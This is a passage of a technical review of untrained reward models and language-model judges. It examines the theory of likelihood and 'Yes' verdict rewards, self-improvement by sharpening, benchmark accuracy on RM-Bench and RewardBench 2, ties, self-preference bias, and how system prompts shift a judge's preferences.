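Training makes the most probable response more probable and never changes the order of the responses. If response 2 is correct, the model gets worse with every round. The second round does change the policy here, unlike in Li and colleagues' argument about repetition, because the penalty stopped the first round before the policy reached the limit of always writing response 1. More rounds only bring the policy closer to that limit.

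Li and colleagues set β to 0.01 in their training run. With α = 1 and the plain sum of log-probabilities, the exponent would be 101, and a fully trained policy would practically never write responses 2 or 3.

The share of correct final answers can still go up or down, because several responses may reach the same answer. Suppose three different solutions, each with a probability of 0.2, reach the correct answer, and one solution with a probability of 0.4 reaches a wrong one. The model is right 60% of the time. After one round with exponent 2, it's right 43% of the time, because the correct answer's probability is split among three solutions. The same training would raise accuracy if the wrong answer's probability were split this way instead.

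A system prompt can change how the responses rank. If only the judge sees it, the judge's probabilities q differ from the starting policy's probabilities p, and the best policy is proportional to p × q^(α/β). Suppose the system prompt changes the judge's probabilities for the three responses to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With α = β, the trained policy writes them 31%, 56% and 13% of the time, so response 2 is now the most common. Any new preference comes only from the system prompt and is limited by how much the prompt changes the judge's probabilities.

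### The experiments used a different sum

The theorems are about the plain sum of token rewards, but Li and colleagues used a discounted sum in their experiments, which multiplies each token's reward by a weight that shrinks along the response. They briefly explain that earlier tokens influence later ones. For the mathematics training run, the weight was 0.95 for the second token, 0.95² for the third, and so on.

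With this weighting, the first 20 tokens of a long response carry about 64% of the total weight, and the first 100 carry more than 99%. If the final answer to a mathematics problem comes at token 300, its weight is about 2 in 10 million. The reward therefore depends almost entirely on how the solution begins. For RM-Bench, a set of labelled comparisons, the factor was 0.93 and the weight never fell below 0.03. With those settings, the first 49 tokens of a 500-token response carry about as much weight as the other 451.

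Discounting also breaks the cancellation in the derivation. The value subtracted for one token no longer matches the value added for the next, so a fraction of every intermediate value stays in the score. This is a problem because next-token prediction doesn't determine those values. Adding the same constant to all the logits in one state raises V for that state by the constant but leaves every probability, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

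In the two-token example, with a discount factor of 0.95, the response scores −1.05 + 0.95 × 3 = 1.80. Adding 5 to both logits at the second position changes the token rewards to −6.05 and 8. The plain sum is still 1.95, but the discounted sum falls to 1.55. Another response that starts with a different token and scores 1.70 would rank below this one before the change and above it afterward. Two models that give identical probabilities to all text can therefore rank the same two responses differently.

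The discounted score may work well, and could work better than the plain sum, for example by reducing the penalty on long responses. But the theorems don't explain its results, which are evidence only of how well the method works in practice.

### What the proof implies for a "Yes" verdict

Li and colleagues argue that their proof also justifies verdict rewards, because "Yes" can be treated as a one-token response. The prompt is then the query, the response being judged and the question, and the reward is α × log P("Yes").

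With only one token, the bound on comparisons shrinks to αε/2, which a real model could plausibly meet. However, the theorem covers comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, here "Yes" and "No" as answers to a question about one email. When a developer compares the "Yes" scores of two emails, each email is in a different prompt, so the term V(prompt) no longer cancels. Showing the judge both emails in one prompt and asking which is better fits the theorem more closely, because both possible answers are then responses to the same prompt.

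The missing step for separate scores is simple. If the model's log-probability of "Yes" is always within ε of the expert's, the model ranks two emails as the expert would whenever the expert's log-probabilities for them differ by more than 2ε. This only restates that the model imitates the expert well, so it needs no inverse reinforcement learning.

The theory also shows what the expert must be good at. The expert has to write good emails more often than bad ones for a likelihood reward, but only has to answer "Yes" more often about good emails for a verdict reward. Someone who can't write well may still be able to judge emails this well, so the verdict reward rests on a different and probably weaker assumption. But if the people who wrote evaluations in the training text were too generous, the model will imitate their generosity.

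### Why a model might improve on its own probabilities

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) studies the plain log-probability reward without assuming an expert. A model can't create information it doesn't already have, so the paper looks for a computational gain instead. Calculating the probability of a finished response is easy, but finding the most probable response is intractable in the worst case. Training can do some of this search in advance. The paper calls this sharpening, because it concentrates the model's probability on responses the model already scores highly.

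Greedy decoding, the usual shortcut of picking the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable response. Suppose the first token is "A" with a probability of 0.6 or "B" with 0.4. Three continuations are equally likely after "A", so each full response has a probability of 0.2. Only one continuation is possible after "B", so that response has a probability of 0.4, but greedy decoding misses it by starting with "A". Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding always finds the most probable response when its probability is above one half, so training only has to sharpen the model to that point.

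The difficulty depends on how often the starting model already writes its most probable response. Huang and colleagues define coverage as the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of that response. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns from the starting model's samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to coverage. If p is 1 in 1,000, the method needs thousands of samples. For a 500-token response in which each token has a probability of 0.9, p is about 10^−23, so the method would need too many samples to be practical.

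The requirement is much milder if a nearly top-scoring response is good enough. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can also avoid the dependence on coverage, though the proof requires a model class with a suitable structure. With this method, when two responses are almost equally probable, their rewards are also almost equal, so training has to be very precise to separate them.

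None of this shows that the most probable response is correct, so Huang and colleagues tested whether it tends to be, using mathematics, logic and multiple-choice science questions and a number puzzle. They sampled up to 50 responses per question and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, and often beat greedy decoding. Correct responses also tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones.

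In some cases, the selection got worse with more samples. With a weak model, the log-probability was a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on school mathematics, the method picked short responses that skipped the reasoning and got the answer wrong. Dividing the log-probability by length, or choosing the most common final answer, generally gave larger gains. Choosing the most common answer avoids the split-probability problem described above, but it only works when responses have a final answer to count.

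They then fine-tuned two models on their own most probable responses. For Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy rose by 19% over greedy decoding on competition mathematics problems, 12% on logic questions, and 2% on school mathematics. These gains are probably near the upper end of what to expect, because they had chosen combinations of model and task where selection already worked well and reported the best checkpoint of each run. All the tasks have a correct answer, and a correlation between probability and correctness on such tasks is little evidence that more probable responses also have better tact or style.

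### When judging is easier than writing

A verdict reward could help for a further reason, which is that a model may recognise a good response more reliably than it produces one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn this idea into a measurement. They take a model's responses, reweight them by a judge's scores, and compare the average quality before and after:

gap = quality of the reweighted responses − quality of the original responses

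Suppose a model writes 100 solutions and 40 are correct. The judge accepts 30 of the correct ones and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 45 accepted solutions, 67% are correct, compared with 40% of all the solutions, a gap of 27 percentage points. The gap is positive exactly when the weights the judge gives the model's own responses are positively correlated with their true quality. A judge that accepts correct and wrong solutions at the same rate gives a gap of zero, however many correct ones it accepts.

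A model that is already right 99% of the time can have a gap of at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also divide the gap on each question by the largest improvement possible on that question. In the example, the judge gains 27 of a possible 60 points, or 44%.

Their experiments are especially relevant to untrained judges because pretrained models, prompted with four worked examples, both wrote and judged the solutions. Each model wrote 128 solutions per question and judged each one once. When the judge wrote an explanation and a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap on mathematics grew steadily with pretraining computation. The smallest models mostly had no gap, even though they solved some of the problems. Using the probability of "Correct" as the score, without an explanation, was less dependable and gave no gap for some models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

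The task mattered at least as much as the model. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models of every size had gaps below one point, including the 72-billion-parameter model, which answered 41% correctly. A model that hasn't learned a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution should be far easier than finding one, only the largest models benefited. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the solutions it accepted were correct, while the smaller ones had gaps close to zero. Song and colleagues suggest that the pretraining data contained examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone checking a sudoku.

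The improvement also runs out. When models were repeatedly trained on their own accepted solutions, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The models became more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to find any correct solution across many attempts, so they had stopped producing some rare correct solutions. Part of the measured progress came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

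When the judge is a separate model, the gap grows with the size of the judge and shrinks with the size of the writer, because a strong writer's mistakes are harder to spot. A small fixed judge may therefore do little to improve a strong policy.

### Guarantees for repeated self-rewarding

Some methods recompute the reward from the updated policy after each round, so the judge is co-trained. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this process in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, with the log-probability as the reward. They describe the starting model by κ, the average of 1/p that Huang's group calls coverage. A model that spreads its probability over many responses has a high κ.

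They prove that a single round can fail badly. In the worst case, the share of prompts on which it fails is at least roughly proportional to the square root of κ/n, where n is the number of samples. They then prove an upper limit on failure after T rounds, which is proportional to:

(1/√n) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives its own top response across all prompts and rounds. The term with κ shrinks exponentially as rounds are added. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeating the rounds overcomes a poor start.

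Under the paper's definitions, however, a poor start still weakens the guarantee after any number of rounds, because the term that remains is at least as large as the one that disappears. The constant c includes round zero, before any training, so it can't be higher than p, the starting model's confidence in its top response, on any prompt. Since κ is an average of 1/p, it can't be larger than 1/c, so √κ can't be larger than 1/√c. If the starting model gives its top response a probability of 1% on every prompt, √κ is 10 and 1/√c is at least 10.

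"Failure" here also means only that the model did not become confident in its own top response to a prompt, whether or not that response is correct. In the table of three responses above, the second round would count as progress even if response 1 were wrong. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds serve to make the model consistent with itself and don't aim at any external preference. Their theorem is therefore about stability, and any gain in quality depends on the top response being good.

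### Why the wording affects a likelihood reward

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so two responses with the same meaning can get very different scores. If a model has one stock phrase for a bad excuse and ten equally likely wordings for a good apology, each wording gets a tenth of the probability of apologising. This lowers its score by log 10, or about 2.3, for a reason unrelated to quality.

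Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied a similar weakness in trained reward models. They compared two kinds, both trained from the same language models on the same preference pairs. An explicit reward model, the usual kind, produces its score through an added output layer. An implicit reward model scores a response by how much training has increased the response's log-probability.

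In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both kinds of model ranked the original responses perfectly. When Razin's group replaced those responses with paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% accuracy, but the implicit ones fell to about 2%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The group explains this drop by analyzing the training updates. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others that could have appeared in the same place, often its synonyms, so training on one way of agreeing can lower the score of another.

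The difference was smaller with ordinary preference data. After training on general chat, explicit models were 67% accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, and implicit models were 60% accurate. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not focus on, implicit models scored higher, with 72% accuracy compared with 62% for explicit models. Their weakness is specific to changes of wording and doesn't extend to all unfamiliar inputs.

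Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models recognised correct routes 99% of the time but couldn't produce any. A model's log-probabilities can therefore be a good test of correctness even when the model can't write a correct response.

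These results don't transfer directly to EndoRM, because all the models tested were trained on preference pairs and the explanation concerns the effects of that training. An untrained likelihood reward also depends on exact tokens, but no experiment here measures how much accuracy it loses when responses are paraphrased. The comparison does give a reason to prefer verdicts. Razin and colleagues also trained models that use the probability of "Yes" as the score, and found that their main conclusions about explicit models held for these too. The judge still takes the response's exact words as input, but its score no longer depends on how likely it was to generate them.

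## How accurate untrained judges are on labelled comparisons

Researchers use benchmarks to measure how often a judge ranks two real responses correctly, which the theorems do not determine. A benchmark is a set of prompts with responses whose order of quality is already known.

### How a benchmark is built and scored

Each item has a prompt, one response labelled as better, and at least one labelled as worse. The judge gets the item right if it gives the better response the highest score. With two responses per item, the share of items it gets right is its pairwise accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. Results from the two formats aren't directly comparable. For example, a judge that ranks the good response above any single bad one 90% of the time will get between 70% and 90%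 of the four-response items right, depending on how often its mistakes fall on the same item.

The meaning of a score also depends on how the responses were labelled. In RewardBench 2, a program checks whether a response follows a precise instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". For mathematics, Malik and colleagues treated the most common answer as correct and then checked every item by hand. For factual accuracy, two language models labelled the responses, and the benchmark includes only those on which both agreed. In the safety part, every item has one response that refuses the request and three that comply. A judge can therefore score well by always favouring refusals, while one with a reasonable but more permissive standard scores badly.

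### The RM-Bench test of EndoRM

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes RM-Bench as a test of sensitivity to subtle changes in content and of robustness to style. Every prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. This gives nine correct-incorrect pairs per prompt. In the easy pairs the correct response is more elaborate, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the incorrect response is more elaborate.

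Li and colleagues tested four ways of getting a score from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RM-Bench and listed the results alongside published ones for trained reward models. RM-Bench has no criteria for individual items, so they used the default system prompt. The test therefore measures how well the model judges quality in general, not how well it applies a developer's instructions.

| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Published average |
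|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndoRM | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Yes/No verdict | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |
| Pairwise comparison | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 61.4 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 42.7 | 29.8 | 15.5 | 75.5 | 44.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (trained) | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |

EndoRM clearly beat the other untrained methods, but its lead of 0.1 points over the best trained model means very little, and the averages may not be comparable. The published average equals the simple mean of the four domains for the trained models but not for the untrained methods, probably because larger domains were given more weight. The simple mean is 71.5% for EndoRM and 60.5% for the Yes/No verdict.

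EndoRM's whole advantage over the Skywork model comes from chat, since it scored lower in the other three domains. Chat has only 129 prompts (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Rubrics*), so an accuracy of 84.7% is uncertain by about six points either way. EndoRM also uses different discount settings for RM-Bench than for the other experiments, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. If they picked the settings that worked best on this benchmark, 70.2% is somewhat too high.

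On mathematics and code, EndoRM was only slightly better than guessing. The trained models did little better, so the weakness isn't specific to untrained judges. A wrong solution on RM-Bench may differ from the right one by a single step or operator, which changes few of the tokens that a likelihood reward adds up. Discounting later tokens makes this worse if the error comes late.

Style had a large effect on accuracy. EndoRM scored 87% on easy pairs, 74% on normal pairs and 49% on hard pairs, close to the Skywork model's 89%, 75% and 47%. The Yes/No verdict fell only from 71% on easy pairs to 58% on hard pairs, where it was the most accurate of the three. Hard pairs are especially relevant to training, because a policy can learn to add detail and formatting much more easily than it can learn to be right. EndoRM's preference for elaborate responses is surprising, because a plain sum of log-probabilities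 penalises length. The discounting has probably removed or reversed that penalty.

All four untrained methods used an instruct model, which weakens the claim that they work without preference data. Testing the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B in the same way would show how much that data contributed, but Li and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### How ties lower the scores

Rating from 1 to 10 did worse than guessing, with 15.5% accuracy on code. This is probably because the judge often gave both programs the same whole number and Li and colleagues counted ties as errors, although they don't state how they handled them. It is much less likely that the judge preferred the wrong program in the other 84.5% of pairs, because a developer could then get an excellent judge of code by reversing its ratings.

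A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that when the ratings differed, they were right as often as the Yes/No verdict, 64.6% of the time. An overall accuracy of 44.2% then implies ties in about 32% of pairs, close to the 35% that Wang, Zhang and Choi found for Llama-3.1-8B on a 1-to-9 scale. With half a point for each tie, the rating method would score 60%, about the same as the pairwise comparison. Ties may also explain the Yes/No verdict's score of 36.8% on code, since a very confident judge can give both programs probabilities that round to the same number.

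In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) of Composo AI measured how ties affect a judge's accuracy. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate the four responses to each of 1,753 RewardBench 2 prompts from 1 to 10, and counted any tie as an error. With one rating per response, 20.4% of prompts ended in a tie and accuracy was 71.7%. When they averaged eight ratings per response, ties fell to 4.5% and accuracy rose to 81.5%. On prompts without a tie, single ratings were right about 90% of the time. Most of the gain came from the first three ratings, and eight ratings cost about five times as much as one.

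The same problem appears with long texts. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted judges that rated each response separately with judges that saw all the responses and picked one. The judges that picked one were consistently more accurate, which the paper attributes to ties among the separate ratings.

A benchmark that counts ties as errors makes a coarse rating look worse than it is as a reward, because a wrong ranking trains the policy towards the worse response, while a tie merely gives it nothing to learn from.

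### Judges with pretraining only

A test of the stronger claim, that pretraining alone produces a usable judge, needs a pretrained model. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, used Qwen3-4B-Base. They showed it a few examples in the prompt, then had it answer a request and predict how GPT-5.4 would score the answer. The scores run from 0 to 9 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The measure of success, which they call calibration, is:

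calibration = (1 − average error / 9)²

For example, when a user asked what type of rifle an AK-47 is, the model wrongly described it as a bullpup, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. The model gave itself 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2 on the five attributes, while GPT-5.4 gave the model 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4. The average error is 3.4 points, so the calibration is 0.39, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

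Before any training for the task, the model's average calibration was 0.63 on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, and between 0.50 and 0.70 on three sets of open-ended requests. A calibration of 0.50 corresponds to an error of at least 2.6 points, and 0.70 to an error of at least 1.5. Llama-3-8B-Base did worse, scoring between 0.37 and 0.58.

These values are well above chance, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is largely present after pretraining. But random guessing is a weak standard here. If GPT-5.4's scores were spread evenly from 0 to 9, a model that always predicted 5 would get a calibration of about 0.53, slightly better than Qwen3-4B-Base did on two of the three sets of requests. If the scores cluster around one value, always guessing that value would do even better. A fixed guess is useless as a reward because it gives every response the same score.

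In a second measurement, on HelpSteer2, the model's five most probable scores included GPT-5.4's score 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five scores chosen at random. This measurement has a similar weakness to the first, because a model that always favoured the five most common scores could also beat 50%. The model's predictions were worst for very good and very bad responses, where a judge's opinion matters most.

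The training method, Self-Evaluation Elicitation, alternates between two steps. In the first, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers and accurate predictions. In the second, the model learns to reproduce GPT-5.4's actual scores and is not trained directly on the answers. Calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.73 on HelpSteer2 and from 0.50 to 0.61 on WildBench, the hardest of the three sets. The gains held when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did the scoring instead.

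Zhang and colleagues emphasise that this took only 160 training examples, but these are prompts that the method reuses over 15 rounds. With eight answers to each prompt per round, GPT-5.4 scored about 19,000 responses. The method reduces the need for prompts and human labels, but it relies heavily on a stronger judge. The improvement also suggests that the untrained predictions were much less accurate than they could have been.

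The experiment doesn't settle whether a pretrained model can rank two responses to the same chat request, as a reward judge must. The clearest positive evidence still comes from experiments by Song's group, in which larger pretrained models could pick out better solutions to math problems.

### Prompted and trained judges on RewardBench 2

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2 by type of task. The first two rows come from Malik and colleagues, the next three from Lail and Markham, and the last two from Yue and colleagues. To make the three sets of results easier to compare, the last column gives the simple mean of five domains. It leaves out the sixth, which tests whether a judge treats equally correct answers alike.

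| Accuracy (%) | Facts | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (trained) | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4, one rating | 76.4 | 34.0 | 61.2 | 87.3 | 70.1 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4, eight ratings and a criterion | 89.1 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 93.2 | 82.8 | 78.6 |
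| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight ratings and a criterion | 86.1 | 68.1 | 89.6 | 94.0 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain prompt | 69.1 | 45.0 | 70.7 | 68.0 | 88.6 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved instructions | 84.4 | 76.1 | 84.7 | 96.4 | 92.3 | 86.8 |

With a plain prompt and a single rating, even a strong model from early 2026 was far less accurate than a trained reward model from 2025 with only 8 billion parameters. A better procedure closed most or all of the gap without changing the model's weights. Lail and Markham added a one-sentence criterion for each domain, such as a reminder to check whether the mathematical steps are valid. With a single rating, this criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on mathematics by 12 points.

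Yue and colleagues had a language model study a judge's attempts at 100 labelled items from each domain and write several sets of judging instructions. They kept the set that worked best on those items and tested it on the remaining items. Mean accuracy rose from 68.3% to 86.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 57.0% to 70.5% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

These gains come partly from learning which answers this benchmark counts as correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most in precise instructions and safety, and an instruction to prefer refusals would raise accuracy in the safety part without improving the model's judgement. The 100 labelled items are also a small preference dataset, even though they affect only the prompt. The test for precise instructions is small, with only about 60 items left once those 100 are set aside.

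More guidance doesn't always make a judge more accurate. When Yue and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write its own checklist for each query before judging, its accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at about 68%. In a sample of Qwen3-8B's errors, the most common fault was a missing criterion, followed by criteria that were too rigid or didn't fit the responses. A model that writes a checklist from the query alone can't base its criteria on how the responses differ.

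### Which tasks suit which judge

Prompted judges do best on mathematics and reasoning. On RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the trained Skywork model by 12 points in mathematics but trailed it in every other domain. On Long-form RewardBench, a trained model with 3 billion parameters had the best overall score, 74.9%, narrowly ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which were only prompted. On the benchmark's reasoning problems, however, the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90%, while the listed trained models scored between 65% and 79%. A prompted judge can work through a solution before giving its verdict, which a scalar reward model can't do.

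Trained models most clearly outperform prompted judges at recognising whether a response stays on topic. The Skywork model got 98% of the focus items right, and no prompted judge in the table got more than 92%. Its lead on safety is smaller and may mostly reflect training on similar rules about refusals.

Both kinds of judge have difficulty with precise instructions because many of these instructions require counting, and language models count poorly when they only read the text. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) describe a request for a response containing the letter p at least 15 times. Response A had 16 and response B had 13. A judge trained to compare responses chose B in all six runs, and in some runs its output stated that only B met the requirement. A judge that could run a short program counted correctly and chose A every time. For such criteria,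 giving the judge a tool seems more useful than giving it preference data.

Liu and Wang also tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training it as a judge. With the same judging procedure, its accuracy across eleven sets of labelled pairs or groups averaged 57.0% before training and 68.1% after. It was trained on about 60,000 judgements by DeepSeek-V4-Flash that agreed with existing preference labels. DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself averaged 71.7% with a prompt alone. The small model had therefore learned to imitate a larger untrained judge, and its main advantage was its lower cost. Higher accuracy on these tests doesn't guarantee a better policy, as Liu and Wang found when they trained policies with rewards from several judges.

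The comparison includes JudgeBench, whose pairs require expert knowledge or careful reasoning. Prompted DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 69% of the knowledge pairs and 82% of the reasoning pairs right. The best specially trained judge with 32 billion parameters scored about the same, with 70% and 80%. Untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 51% and 54%, barely better than chance. On these pairs, a model's size and general ability matter much more than training to judge.

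Labels for formal proofs are unusually reliable because a computer can check the proofs. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) has 250 pairs of proofs with five kinds of inserted error. When judges scored each proof separately, prompted Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 52% to 78% of pairs, depending on the kind of error. GPT-5.2 was right on 34% to 52%, and Skywork-Critic-70B, a trained judge, on 12% to 68%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which was built to write such proofs, never exceeded 16%. Ties or unusable answers probably explain the lowest figures, but this model was still not a usable judge of proofs, despite its skill at writing them.

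Newer models have overtaken all the prompted judges in these tests, so the figures probably understate the accuracy a developer could achieve in December 2026. The differences in accuracy between tasks may last longer than the exact scores.

### Self-preference

A judge that prefers its own responses may be biased, or its responses may be better. Suppose a judge picks its own response over a rival's 70% of the time, and reliable outside judges prefer the judge's response in 60% of the same comparisons. Better quality then explains 10 of the 20 points above an even split, and self-preference explains the other 10.

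*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, makes this separation with ranks. Several models answer the same question, and all of them rank the answers. For each answer:

bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A rank of 1 is best, so a positive value means the writer ranks its answer higher than the outside judges do. If the outside judges rank an answer 2.6 on average and its writer ranks it 2, the bias is 0.6. If everyone ranks it first, the bias is zero, even when the writer always picks its own answer. A model can also be biased towards an answer it ranks second to last, if all the outside judges rank it last.

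*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also measures a judge's bias by comparing its verdicts with those of three outside models, which it treats as correct. It found that a judge's self-preference depends partly on the style of the responses and on the data used to train the judge after pretraining. This suggests that judges favour a familiar writing style, which may also lead them to favour responses from related models.

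Estimates of how much models favour their own answers are less satisfactory. In the 2023 tests behind MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers considered the data too limited to establish a bias. These figures are old, and the human judges may have missed errors themselves.

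When outside judges are used to estimate a judge's bias toward its own responses, the estimate depends on which outside judges are chosen. Those that share the judge's preferences will also overrate its responses, so the measured bias will be too small. The measured bias can also be too large, because weaker judges may fail to recognize when the judge's response is better. The three reference models in *Beyond the Surface* were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all much weaker than current judges. Where answers can be checked, a cleaner measure is how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one.

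Self-preference could also distort the benchmarks. For four of the five parts of *Long-form RewardBench*, GPT-4o wrote the criteria and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the resulting labels. A judge from either family might agree with those labels because it has similar preferences. The effect can't be very strong, though, since GPT-4o scored only 61% overall at picking the best response.

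The most obvious form of self-preference, a bonus for familiar style, may do little harm in training. All the responses to a prompt usually come from the same policy, so if the judge gives each of them the same bonus, subtracting the group's mean removes it. Self-preference is a problem when the judge favors whichever of those responses are most typical of its own output. A verdict reward may do this to some degree, while a likelihood reward largely measures how typical each response is of the judge.

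## Whether a system prompt controls what the judge prefers

A judge's scores can favour good responses in general without reflecting the particular preference in its system prompt. If a developer edits the prompt to favour short answers, short answers should score higher than before. Li and colleagues tested whether EndoRM's scores follow the prompt. They used four system prompts, which describe a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk show host, and a set of labelled pairs for each of these domains. They ran the same model with each prompt on all four sets.

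| Pairwise accuracy (%) | Academy data | Business data | Literature and art data | Entertainment data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy prompt (researcher) | 76.89 | 67.17 | 57.45 | 52.57 |
| Business prompt (manager) | 65.09 | 69.21 | 51.44 | 51.17 |
| Literature prompt (poet) | 32.00 | 32.94 | 62.97 | 36.12 |
| Entertainment prompt (host) | 30.41 | 38.65 | 38.69 | 72.09 |

Each column uses the same pairs for every prompt, so any difference within a column comes from the prompt. The matching prompt scores highest in every column. It helps most on the entertainment data, where the host prompt reaches 72% and the others score between 36% and 53%. On the business data, the manager prompt beats the researcher prompt by only two points.

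The figures near 30% are not failures, because the labelled winner in the academy data is always the researcher's response, and a judge that follows the poet prompt should often choose a different one.

### How the preferred responses were written

*Everyone Deserves A Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) built the pairs from 13,000 queries. Each query has four answers from gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, each written under a different system prompt, and a fifth taken from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. In the academy data, the response written under the researcher prompt counts as better than each of the other four, and the other sets work the same way. Nobody compared the responses, so the label only records which prompt produced the text. Li and colleagues gave the judge those same four prompts.

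One query is a request for a ten-word sentence beginning with "I love". The poet prompt produced "I love the poetry of raindrops on my window pane", and the researcher prompt produced "I love spending time exploring new places with my friends". The researcher's sentence is the correct choice in the academy data, although nothing about it is academic.

A likelihood reward has an advantage in this test because text written under a prompt is usually more probable under that prompt. Suppose one model both writes and judges. R stands for its probabilities for responses under the researcher prompt, and P for those under the poet prompt. If the judge has the researcher prompt, the researcher's response leads the poet's by this much log-probability on average:

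average lead = KL(P, R) + H(P) − H(R)

KL, the measure used in the drift penalty, is never negative and grows as the two prompts lead to more different text. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a prompt's responses are. The researcher's response therefore scores higher on average unless researcher text is much less predictable than poet text. The formula has no term for quality. In the test, GPT-3.5 wrote the responses and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged them, so the formula holds only approximately, but instruct models probably respond to a request to act like a poet in similar ways.

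The entropy terms may explain why EndoRM did worst with the poet prompt. Poetic wording is hard to predict, so the poet's response starts at a disadvantage even when the judge has the matching prompt. Reward models trained for the task can recognise these responses well. Cheng and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each domain, and their best set scored 85% on literature and art, where EndoRM scored 63%. The same set scored 81% on academy and 78% on business.

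A prompt can also change the scores a lot without changing the winner. Suppose the researcher's response has a log-probability of −40 under the researcher prompt, and the poet's response has −80. Under the poet prompt, the two log-probabilities are −55 and −60. The researcher's lead falls from 40 to 5, but the researcher's response still scores higher.

Li and colleagues report no result without a system prompt, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy each prompt adds. Using the researcher prompt for all four sets would give an average accuracy of 63.5%, compared with 70.3% using each set's matching prompt. One prompt can do this well because a quarter of the comparisons in each set are against the Alpaca answer. Every pair of domain responses appears in two sets with opposite labels, so a judge that prefers the same response whatever the system prompt gets half of those comparisons right.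 If it also always ranks the Alpaca answer last, it scores 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 100% = 62.5%.

The prompts do affect what the judge prefers, since fixed preferences could not produce the differences within the columns. But the test measures whether the judge can tell which prompt a response came from. In reinforcement learning, all the responses to a query usually come from one policy under one prompt. A developer who wants scholarly answers needs to know which of eight such responses is the most scholarly, and the test includes no pairs from the same policy and prompt.

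Cheng and colleagues' four trained models averaged 83%, well above EndoRM, but each needed about 49,000 pairs from its domain, while EndoRM needed only a paragraph of text per domain.

### A larger set of system messages

Li and colleagues also tested EndoRM on a much wider range of preferences, using data from *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024). For each of about 66,000 instructions, Lee, Park and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write three system messages and a response to the instruction under each message. Each message combines preferences about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For example, one message for a question about comparing the lengths of two strings in Python describes a mentor whose audience knows basic programming and should see several solutions.

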